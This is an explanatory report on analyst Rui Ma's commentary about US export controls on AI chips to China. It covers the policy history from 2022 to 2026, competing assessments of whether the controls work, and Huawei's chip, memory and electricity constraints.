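# Rui Ma on US chip export controls and US–China AI competition

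## Who Rui Ma is and what the chip controls restrict

Rui Ma is a US-based analyst of Chinese technology and the founder of Tech Buzz China, a research firm and newsletter for investors. She often comments on US–China competition in artificial intelligence, much of which depends on chips. Since October 2022 the US government has banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them, or required licenses for those sales. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also limited how many American chips its companies may buy.

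### Career and outlets

According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Ma has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley, spent a decade working on private equity and mergers at Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and the Raine Group, and was an investment partner at the start-up fund 500 Startups. She founded Tech Buzz China in 2018 to explain Chinese tech companies to investors and entrepreneurs. She also runs the TBC Syndicate, which invests in young companies that have links to Chinese technology or borrow ideas from it.

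Her claims appear in several places and do not all carry the same authority. Tech Buzz China publishes research, some of it with co-authors. Her personal Substack newsletter is free, appears about once a month and carries her own opinions. On Reletter's page *Rui’s Substack*, she describes it as based on "frequent trips, close reading, and long-running conversations rather than hot takes". On X she posts shorter comments and passes on other people's numbers. One Substack essay, about electricity, starts from an estimate by the bank Macquarie that she had shared on X, and adds her own interpretation. The business magazine The Wire China also lists her as a columnist on its contributor page, *Rui Ma*.

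Ma also works outside Tech Buzz China. Asia Society's *China's Tech Front* (2025), the announcement of a panel held that August, lists her as Chief Operating Officer of AlphaWatch.AI. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists her as an "Advisor" there, but it also lists her old analyst post at Merrill Lynch as current, so Asia Society's description, which can be dated to 2025, is probably more reliable.

### Her audiences

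Most of her work is for investors and entrepreneurs outside China. In Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*, an interview from her podcasting days, she said she chose topics for those listeners, or sometimes because the press had got a story wrong. The agency Speakers Connect offers her as a speaker.

People who work on policy consult her too. She spoke on the Asia Society panel of 22 August 2025 with Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the society's Center for China Analysis, and Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI at the office of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They discussed China's remaining bottlenecks in graphics chips, robotics and brain-computer interfaces, and the mood among investors, and guessed where the next surprise on the scale of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, would come from.

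Ma spoke earlier to the China Research Group, which British Conservative MPs founded in 2020. The transcript, *China's tech landscape*, is undated, but the semiconductor analyst John Lee mentioned in the session that the European Union had announced its Chips Act "just yesterday". That puts the session on 9 February 2022, eight months before the first of the current controls. When Ma spoke there about US "sanctions" and Chinese semiconductors, she must have meant earlier measures, such as those against Huawei. She also told the MPs that her main subject was internet platforms, and the chair, Tom Tugendhat, asked Lee about the effects of sanctions.

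### How she gathers evidence

Ma gathers much of her material in person, at conferences and on tours of Chinese companies that she leads for investors. One tour, which she described on her Substack, covered Beijing, Shanghai, Hefei and Shenzhen in five days. Some of her meetings are confidential. She also reads Chinese sources and relays them in English, as she did with a scientists' forum in Yunnan province whose speakers described the world they expect by 2049.

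A visitor can find out whether a start-up has a working product, which chips its engineers use and what excites local investors, all of which are hard to learn from California. Knowing the language and the companies also helps to correct lazy coverage. At the China Research Group session, Ma said that "rectification" described Beijing's 2021 campaign against internet companies better than "crackdown", the usual word in Western newspapers, because American law would have stopped the practices for which Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan paid fines. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese law at Leiden University, agreed about most of the new rules, except those on private tutoring, where he thought the government had deliberately destroyed billions of dollars of company value.

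Her claims at the same session about what Chinese companies privately thought were weaker, because executives who depend on the Communist Party's goodwill seldom tell a visitor that they resent its policies. She said the platforms were "largely bought in" to common prosperity, the Party's programme for narrowing gaps in wealth, and that it was "pretty obvious" their large donations were not a tax in disguise. Tugendhat answered drily that Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, might have a view on how voluntary the giving was.

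The same difficulty is greater with chips. A company that trains its models on smuggled Nvidia hardware has strong reason to hide it, and one under pressure to use Huawei's chips has a reason to praise them. Visitors can't learn from a tour how many working chips Huawei's suppliers make in a year. The firms that agree to receive foreign investors also aren't a fair sample of Chinese industry, and when a meeting was confidential, readers have to take Ma's word for what she heard.

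Ma told Telum Media that her podcast never invited company representatives "because we worry about objectivity", and that its guests tended to be consultants and advisers. Investors join her tours, by contrast, to meet the companies.

She also has a commercial interest. Ma sells research on China and trips to it, and she told the China Research Group that her firm also invests in Chinese technology. Her business does better when foreigners believe that Chinese companies are worth studying, and it needs those companies to keep granting access. She less obviously gains from any particular chip policy, since tighter controls make Chinese chipmakers more interesting to her clients, while looser ones help the Chinese AI companies that buy from Nvidia. Her business could bias her toward finding Chinese technology impressive in general, though clients who lose money on bad advice would restrain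 that bias somewhat.

### Accelerators, training and inference

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. A single multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers rate a chip by how many FLOPs it can do per second, and they measure the work of making a model by the total FLOPs it took. "Compute" is a loose term for the computing power available to a company or country.

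A language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, the first and more expensive stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each one from those before it, and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. In post-training, engineers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Inference means running the finished model to answer users.

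A common rule of thumb gives the size of a pre-training run:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute, can do almost 10¹⁵ a second, though large clusters might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H200s would finish the training run in about two and a half weeks.

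Inference needs only the two operations per parameter for each token, but it continues for as long as people use the model. Its speed often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly the chip can fetch the parameters from memory. So a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can serve users quite well and still be a poor choice for pre-training. Reinforcement learning falls between pre-training and inference, because the model has to write out its trial answers before anything can grade them.

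### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules in October 2022. They restricted chipmaking tools and chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's two best products at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly but did AI arithmetic at the same speed.

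BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and scored chips on "total processing performance", which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and chips with high performance for their area needed one at lower scores. The A800 and H800 failed the new test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for an H200. The H20's lower processing performance and fast memory made it much better suited to inference than to pre-training.

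American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the government stopped sales of the H20 to China, then reversed itself about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then, Chinese regulators were becoming the obstacle to sales. That summer they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

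The H200 was a much larger concession. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications individually. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which enter the United States from Taiwan before going to China. The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

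On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for export controls, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese officials were still deciding how many to let in. They had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if each company stated how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), a Korean account of the plan, added that companies could use the H200s only for training and would have to run inference on Chinese chips. Analysts whom Feng (2026) consulted for *Game-changer?* thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still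 meant to become self-sufficient.

ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each buyer far more, perhaps up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, a figure from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

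Nvidia's accounts give a firmer and smaller figure. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price, so most of the Hong Kong stock cannot have come from that quarter's licensed sales. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

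In the same week the United States also tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres abroad without importing anything. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, which works out at roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users, and formally repeals most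 of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed content with it, telling CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The bureau is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

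## What Ma says the controls do, and two rival views

The fullest statement on the controls from Ma's firm, Tech Buzz China, is a mid-2026 article, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). It checks several claims about Chinese AI hardware against a transcript, leaked that July, of a private investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Ryan Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning, led the work and concludes that restricting the best hardware "can slow Chinese developers and raise their costs". But he thinks the restrictions may increasingly affect how those developers design models and clusters, rather than whether they can build them. Ma's firm published the article jointly with Cunningham, but the conclusion is not a personal statement by Ma.

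Her own remarks are briefer. After leading two trips in April 2026, she wrote in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready* (2026) about companies "working around China's scarce compute environment". These companies tune how they use chips, manage clusters that mix different hardware, and run virtual machines, which divide one physical computer among several jobs. She called this work less glamorous than building the biggest model, but "a very real part of the market".

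### How engineers get more from scarce chips

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into separate blocks, the experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. To estimate the training work, engineers put only the active parameters into the usual rule of thumb. LongCat 2.0, made by the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token on average, and learned from about 35 trillion tokens:

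6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

With all 1.6 trillion parameters active, the same text would have required 33 times as much arithmetic. That comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since a much smaller dense model could probably match LongCat's quality.

Even with this saving, the cluster must hold all the parameters in memory, and data must constantly move between chips because the experts sit on different ones. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, chips running a large model can spend up to half their time communicating, and Chinese clusters have slower connections than Nvidia's. Adding more domestic chips therefore doesn't raise usable performance in proportion.

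A lab can also use shorter numbers. Storing a parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs and the data the chip has to move. DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit format that covers both very small and very large values. Huawei's Ascend 910C can't do FP8 arithmetic, so DeepSeek has converted its models to run on that chip in INT8, which uses whole numbers on an evenly spaced scale. Both formats round more coarsely than 16-bit formats, and the errors can become bad enough to interrupt a long training run.

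Mixed clusters are harder to use for pre-training because chips from different companies use different software, connections and number formats, yet would all have to exchange results at every step. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Giving each brand a separate job is easier. One can run the model for users, a second can generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, and a third can run small experiments, which leaves the best uniform cluster free for pre-training. SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have software that assigns work in this way.

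Meituan went further and seems to have designed LongCat around the weaknesses of its chips. The company said the chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. LongCat uses only part of the preceding text at each step and predicts several tokens at once. It also has a 135-billion-parameter table of common token patterns, so it can look up some things it would otherwise have to compute. The table is too big for any one chip, so Meituan's engineers spread it over many. They also arranged the machines in tightly linked groups of up to 48, which the company says raised training throughput by about 30%.

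### The case that the controls work

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after running its policy research team, defended the controls in January 2025 on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1, and commentators were saying that the controls had failed. Brundage agreed that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be efficient, but he said that an efficient lab still wants more chips. If having fewer chips helped, he argued, the United States could improve its own labs by taking chips away from them. Liang had said that money was never his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Brundage added that even if someone shrank the best possible model to its smallest size, a country would want to run many copies of it on many problems, and each copy needs chips. He thought the controls were flawed but not counterproductive.

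Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the controls as firmly as Brundage but disagrees with him about their effect on DeepSeek. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that same month, he wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American labs and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and he guessed that the big American labs had two or three times as many. He argued that the controls were not designed to stop a purchase of that size. He expected AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything to take millions of chips, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Smuggling $100 billion worth of chips, he argued, would be much harder to hide than smuggling $1 billion worth. Amodei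 has a stake in the controls too, because his company competes with Chinese labs.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, argues from chip production that they are working. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, he called Huawei's weakness "evidence that the controls are working". He expected Huawei to make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions, and the research group Epoch AI estimates slightly less. On a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he compared the policy to boiling a frog. The compute used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose chip stock grows slowly falls further behind each year.

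The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, answered that Chinese models were only three to six months behind after more than three years of controls. McGuire replied that the controls were already having an effect, and that Chinese companies keep saying they lack compute.

Some rough arithmetic makes their positions easier to reconcile. Suppose that leading labs use 4.2 times as much compute each year, and that better methods and hardware make each dollar spent on compute go four times as far, which is Amodei's guess at the trend. The leaders' effective compute then grows about 17-fold a year. A lab with equally good methods but a steady tenth of the leaders' compute would reach each milestone about ten months after them, and each further halving of its share would add about three months. So a severe shortage of chips can look like a modest delay. This also fits Cunningham's conclusion better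 than it first appears to, because the models he has in mind, such as LongCat, were still built but trail the leading American ones. The remaining dispute is over how much a delay of some months is worth, and Mallaby thinks putting AI to use quickly may matter more.

Ma agrees with this side that the scarcity is real. The United States "still has a clear semiconductor advantage", she wrote after the April trips, and she expected the next six to twelve months to show whether the gap was widening, narrowing or becoming more uneven. But she thinks the United States also clearly leads in risk capital, whereas McGuire wrote that the American lead rests on compute alone and that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else. Ma says ChatGPT didn't come from China because Chinese investors would not have funded years of research with no product or customer in sight. DeepSeek, which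 had a hedge fund behind it, was an exception. If Ma is right about funding, more chips alone would not have closed the gap.

### The case that they failed

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taiwan in May 2025, "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," as Vaid (2025) reported in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*. He argues that a Chinese company that can't buy the best chip will buy the second best. Its money then pays for Huawei's next design, and its engineers write software for Huawei's chips, which makes switching easier for the next customer. He also said the controls gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. In May 2026, he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" that market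 to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that no American argued harder for those sales, and that billions of dollars were at stake. He resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board said input from the US government had made it confident he posed no risk to national security.

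People who don't sell chips make a similar case. Analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *Back to the Future* that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Milton Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, says that Washington is building up the rival it fears. But in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he also points out that Beijing started a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's products. Given that determination, Beijing would probably have promoted Chinese chips whatever Washington did.

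Nvidia's lost market share is also weaker evidence than Huang suggests. Any ban on selling a product will cut the seller's share, and this one was meant to limit China's compute. Huawei could take most of a market that is short of chips and still supply much less compute than Nvidia would have.

Ma made a better argument for Huang's side in February 2022, at the China Research Group session. She said Beijing had been trying to build a chip industry since its first national fund in 2014 but had failed to attract people to it, because people don't choose a career to serve the national interest. American sanctions then created a market for Chinese chips, she said, and without them China would not have seen so many engineers return from abroad to start companies, or so much investment. She had also read that pay had risen faster for chip workers than for anyone else the year before. John Lee,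 on the same panel, said that the measures against Huawei had badly hurt its phone business abroad, but that the lost sales had gone mainly to other Chinese companies.

Her account explains why subsidies alone had not worked, which Huang's market-share figures can't do. But the world was short of chips in 2021, which would have raised chip engineers' pay in China with or without sanctions. She was also speaking before the broad limits on chipmaking tools, which McGuire says are why SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't get past an older generation of production technology. American policy has thus raised demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce, and new engineers and money help only as far as the factories can use them.

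### Would Chinese labs have become efficient anyway?

Many people on both sides assume that the controls made Chinese labs efficient. The Brookings Institution's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) even suggested that they might be speeding up Chinese progress.

The timing fits this poorly. DeepSeek bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the controls had little effect before October 2023. In written testimony for the House science committee, AI policy specialist Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to its parent, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had long worked on getting more out of its computers. Google researchers had also published very large mixture-of-experts models before the first controls.

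Training costs were falling in America too. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 hours of H800 time for its V3 model, and Allen noted that at $2 an hour the training run comes to about $5.6 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and had finished training nine to twelve months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, and V3 was also behind the American models by a factor of two, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still been on trend. If "a few $10M's" means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is more than the trend would predict.

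That reasoning depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which is Amodei's guess. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone improved efficiency 1.68-fold a year. At that rate a model on trend would have cost a little under a third as much, and DeepSeek would look unusually good. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since, and the older figure leaves out hardware, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.68. So DeepSeek was efficient, but perhaps not efficient enough to need a special explanation.

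American labs also have a reason to use compute efficiently, since they too complain of a shortage. Chinese labs may have had more compute than the controls would suggest. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) used tracking data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, or roughly 700,000 to a million chips, depending on the model. Amodei had doubted that anyone could smuggle a million chips.

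The controls probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on more than how fast efficiency improved. A lab with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had little reason to convert its models for the Ascend 910C, or to build LongCat around chips with too little memory. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, wrote in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that scarcity "likely incentivized" many of the methods that Chinese labs have since released openly. American labs can use those methods too, on many more chips.

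Some of the apparent efficiency may come from American models. In distillation, a lab sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mallaby gave the example of physics, where a lab once had to pay people with doctorates to write problems and worked solutions. A follower can now get both by querying a model that has already learned the subject. McGuire said on the same Council on Foreign Relations podcast that distillation makes Chinese labs "less reliant on compute", and that it helps them more as American models improve. He added that it doesn't replace all of training and doesn't help with inference. A lab that only distilled would also have to wait for others to build better models. Brundage was unsure how well distillation would work in the long run, and Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had done it. None of them estimated how much it contributes,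 so it's unclear how much of the Chinese labs' efficiency is their own.

### Where Ma has been sceptical, and where silent

Ma doesn't accept every report of Chinese progress. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and Ma posted her doubts about the story. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. A working Chinese version would remove one of the main obstacles that McGuire's case depends on, so an analyst who only wanted to promote Chinese technology would have had good reason to welcome the report.

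Ma has said much less about the policy itself. She doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the October 2022 rules as such, the H20 ban and its reversal, or the H200 licences. Nor does she seem to have said whether Washington should keep, tighten or repeal the controls. Her 2022 remarks don't show which she favours. Someone can believe that sanctions helped create China's chip industry and still oppose lifting them, since the engineers and investors they attracted would not all leave if Nvidia came back.

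## Can Chinese chips and cheap electricity make up for restricted Nvidia chips?

In the leaked investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he rated as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Cunningham found that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but far too favorable to Huawei for training. A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can buy and power enough of them. Ma is best known in this debate for a post about electricity, but the supply of chips is the harder problem.

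### How an Ascend compares with an Nvidia chip

Cunningham compared Nvidia's GB300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest accelerator that has the faster memory.

| | Ascends needed to match one GB300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 | Chip specifications |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 | Chip specifications |
| Inference | 3 to 5 | Cunningham's model of whole systems |
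| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 | Cunningham's model of whole systems |

The model's estimate of the inference gap for the 950DT alone is 2.9 to 3.3. Inference depends mostly on memory speed, where Huawei is only a factor of two behind. Training depends more on arithmetic, and slow connections or broken chips delay the whole cluster.

The two modelled rows could be too favourable to Huawei, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to widen the gap. Epoch AI also compared the chips on price, assuming $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for the similar B300. At those prices, both companies' chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, but Nvidia's provide 3.4 times as much arithmetic. A company that mainly runs models for users could therefore choose Ascends for ordinary business reasons.

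DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would provide much of the capacity needed for that purpose. Cunningham estimates that they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller V4 Flash. He infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid demand is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chatbot.

None of this shows that Huawei's chips pre-trained V4. Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the model's training, but "training" can mean any of several stages. The clearest public case is for post-training, a later stage. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) relayed a Shenzhen government statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had done this work. Much of post-training suits the same chips as inference. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for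 China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) noted the same week that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the rest of training.

### LongCat's 50,000 chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese companies can pre-train a large model without Nvidia. Cunningham checked whether the claim was physically possible, starting from the roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs that the training run required:

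10²⁵ FLOPs ≈ 1.7 million chip-days ≈ 33 days on 50,000 chips

Meituan disclosed the parameters and tokens behind the FLOP count and said it had used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Converting FLOPs to chip-days depends on Cunningham's assumptions. Meituan did not name the chip, but one with less memory than the H800's 80 GB can't be the Ascend 910C or the 950 series, so Cunningham assumed something like the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB. He also assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed while working and made progress for between 40% and 75% of the elapsed time.

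The 30% utilisation figure comes from a tuned Huawei training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. LongCat's cluster was eight times larger, and larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication. At 15%, the run would have taken 66 days, which is still practical. So the claim is believable, but this calculation can't show how efficiently Meituan trained the model, and Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. The company says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state.

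The word "domestic" may also need qualifying. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of the controls. Those dies fit both the 910B and the 910C. If Meituan used 910Bs, Chinese engineers designed the chips, but TSMC may have made part of them.

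LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. As an example of a stronger model, Cunningham used Moonshot's Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, so he assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would train such a model in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would need about five days.

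The final training run may also account for a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial models and post-training. Cunningham concludes that a mostly domestic programme at K3's scale would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year.

### Supernodes

To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them. In an ordinary data centre, fast links connect the eight accelerators within each server, but data moves much more slowly between servers. A supernode extends the fast links to hundreds or thousands of chips, which particularly helps mixture-of-experts models. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 GPUs in one rack.

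Ma went to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 partly to see these machines. Huawei demonstrated a 1,024-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD there and described a version in which 8,192 chips work as a single computer. Huawei also plans "SuperClusters" of more than 500,000 chips. Ma (2026) writes in *WAIC 2026* that the strategy was familiar, but she was struck by how many other companies had adopted it. ZTE, for example, showed a supernode with optical switching that accepts accelerators from five smaller Chinese chipmakers. That could save each of those chipmakers from having to design such a system itself.

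Her report is a good guide to what the companies are trying to build, but a trade-fair demonstration doesn't show how much of it they can deliver. The approach also needs more electricity for the same computing power. CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system but uses 3.9 times the electricity.

### Too few chips and too little memory

MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from a German institute that studies China, points out that Huawei's supernodes need more chips to compete with Nvidia's systems, while projected Chinese output is a fraction of domestic demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips. One of Huawei's 500,000-chip SuperClusters would use a third of that Ascend output. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's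 that of 23 million.

MERICS stresses that all Chinese AI chip companies depend on one manufacturer, SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have spare capacity and thought the real constraint was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. They calculated that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them. Patel and colleagues thought China could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, but they forecast fewer than one million Ascends if it got no more foreign HBM.

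Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is well above that forecast. Half of those chips are 950PRs, a version with slower memory that China can make in quantity. Huawei uses them for reading prompts, a stage that depends less on memory speed, although Patel and colleagues had thought such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the remaining foreign memory, including some smuggled in during 2025.

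Their forecast for Chinese-made HBM was much more accurate. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI now estimates enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with smuggled memory allowing another 80,000. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's computing power through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

By those numbers, Cunningham's 50,000 to 100,000 chips for a K3-scale programme would be a sixth to a third of the 950DTs Huawei makes in 2026. China could supply a few labs at that scale but not a whole industry. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

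In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

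The method is indirect, and their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites misses the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or get from smugglers, so it is better evidence about Huawei than about all the computing power available to Chinese labs. But Inner Mongolia's plentiful electricity hasn't made Horinger any bigger than Huawei's chip supply allows.

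### The "solved problem" post

Ma posted about electricity on X in August 2025, after touring China's AI centres. She wrote that "everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given" and that China considered it a "solved problem", while people in the United States were arguing about whether the grid could supply enough power for AI. She credited investment in hydropower and nuclear technology for China's "secure and inexpensive" supply, a phrase that Tom's Hardware repeated in *AI experts warn that China is miles ahead of the US*.

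Ma's post went viral, to her surprise. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article, opened with the post and included her caveat that she was no energy expert and was going by her meetings. In the rest of the headline, Fortune said the American grid was so weak that "the race may already be over". Ma didn't say this in the passages Roytburg quoted, and neither did David Fishman, the Chinese electricity specialist who supplied most of the evidence. Fishman said that China had always kept at least 80% to 100% more capacity than it needed, compared with a typical margin of 15% in American regional grids. He thought the United States couldn't compete "on the energy infrastructure front", which is a much narrower claim than saying it has lost the AI race.

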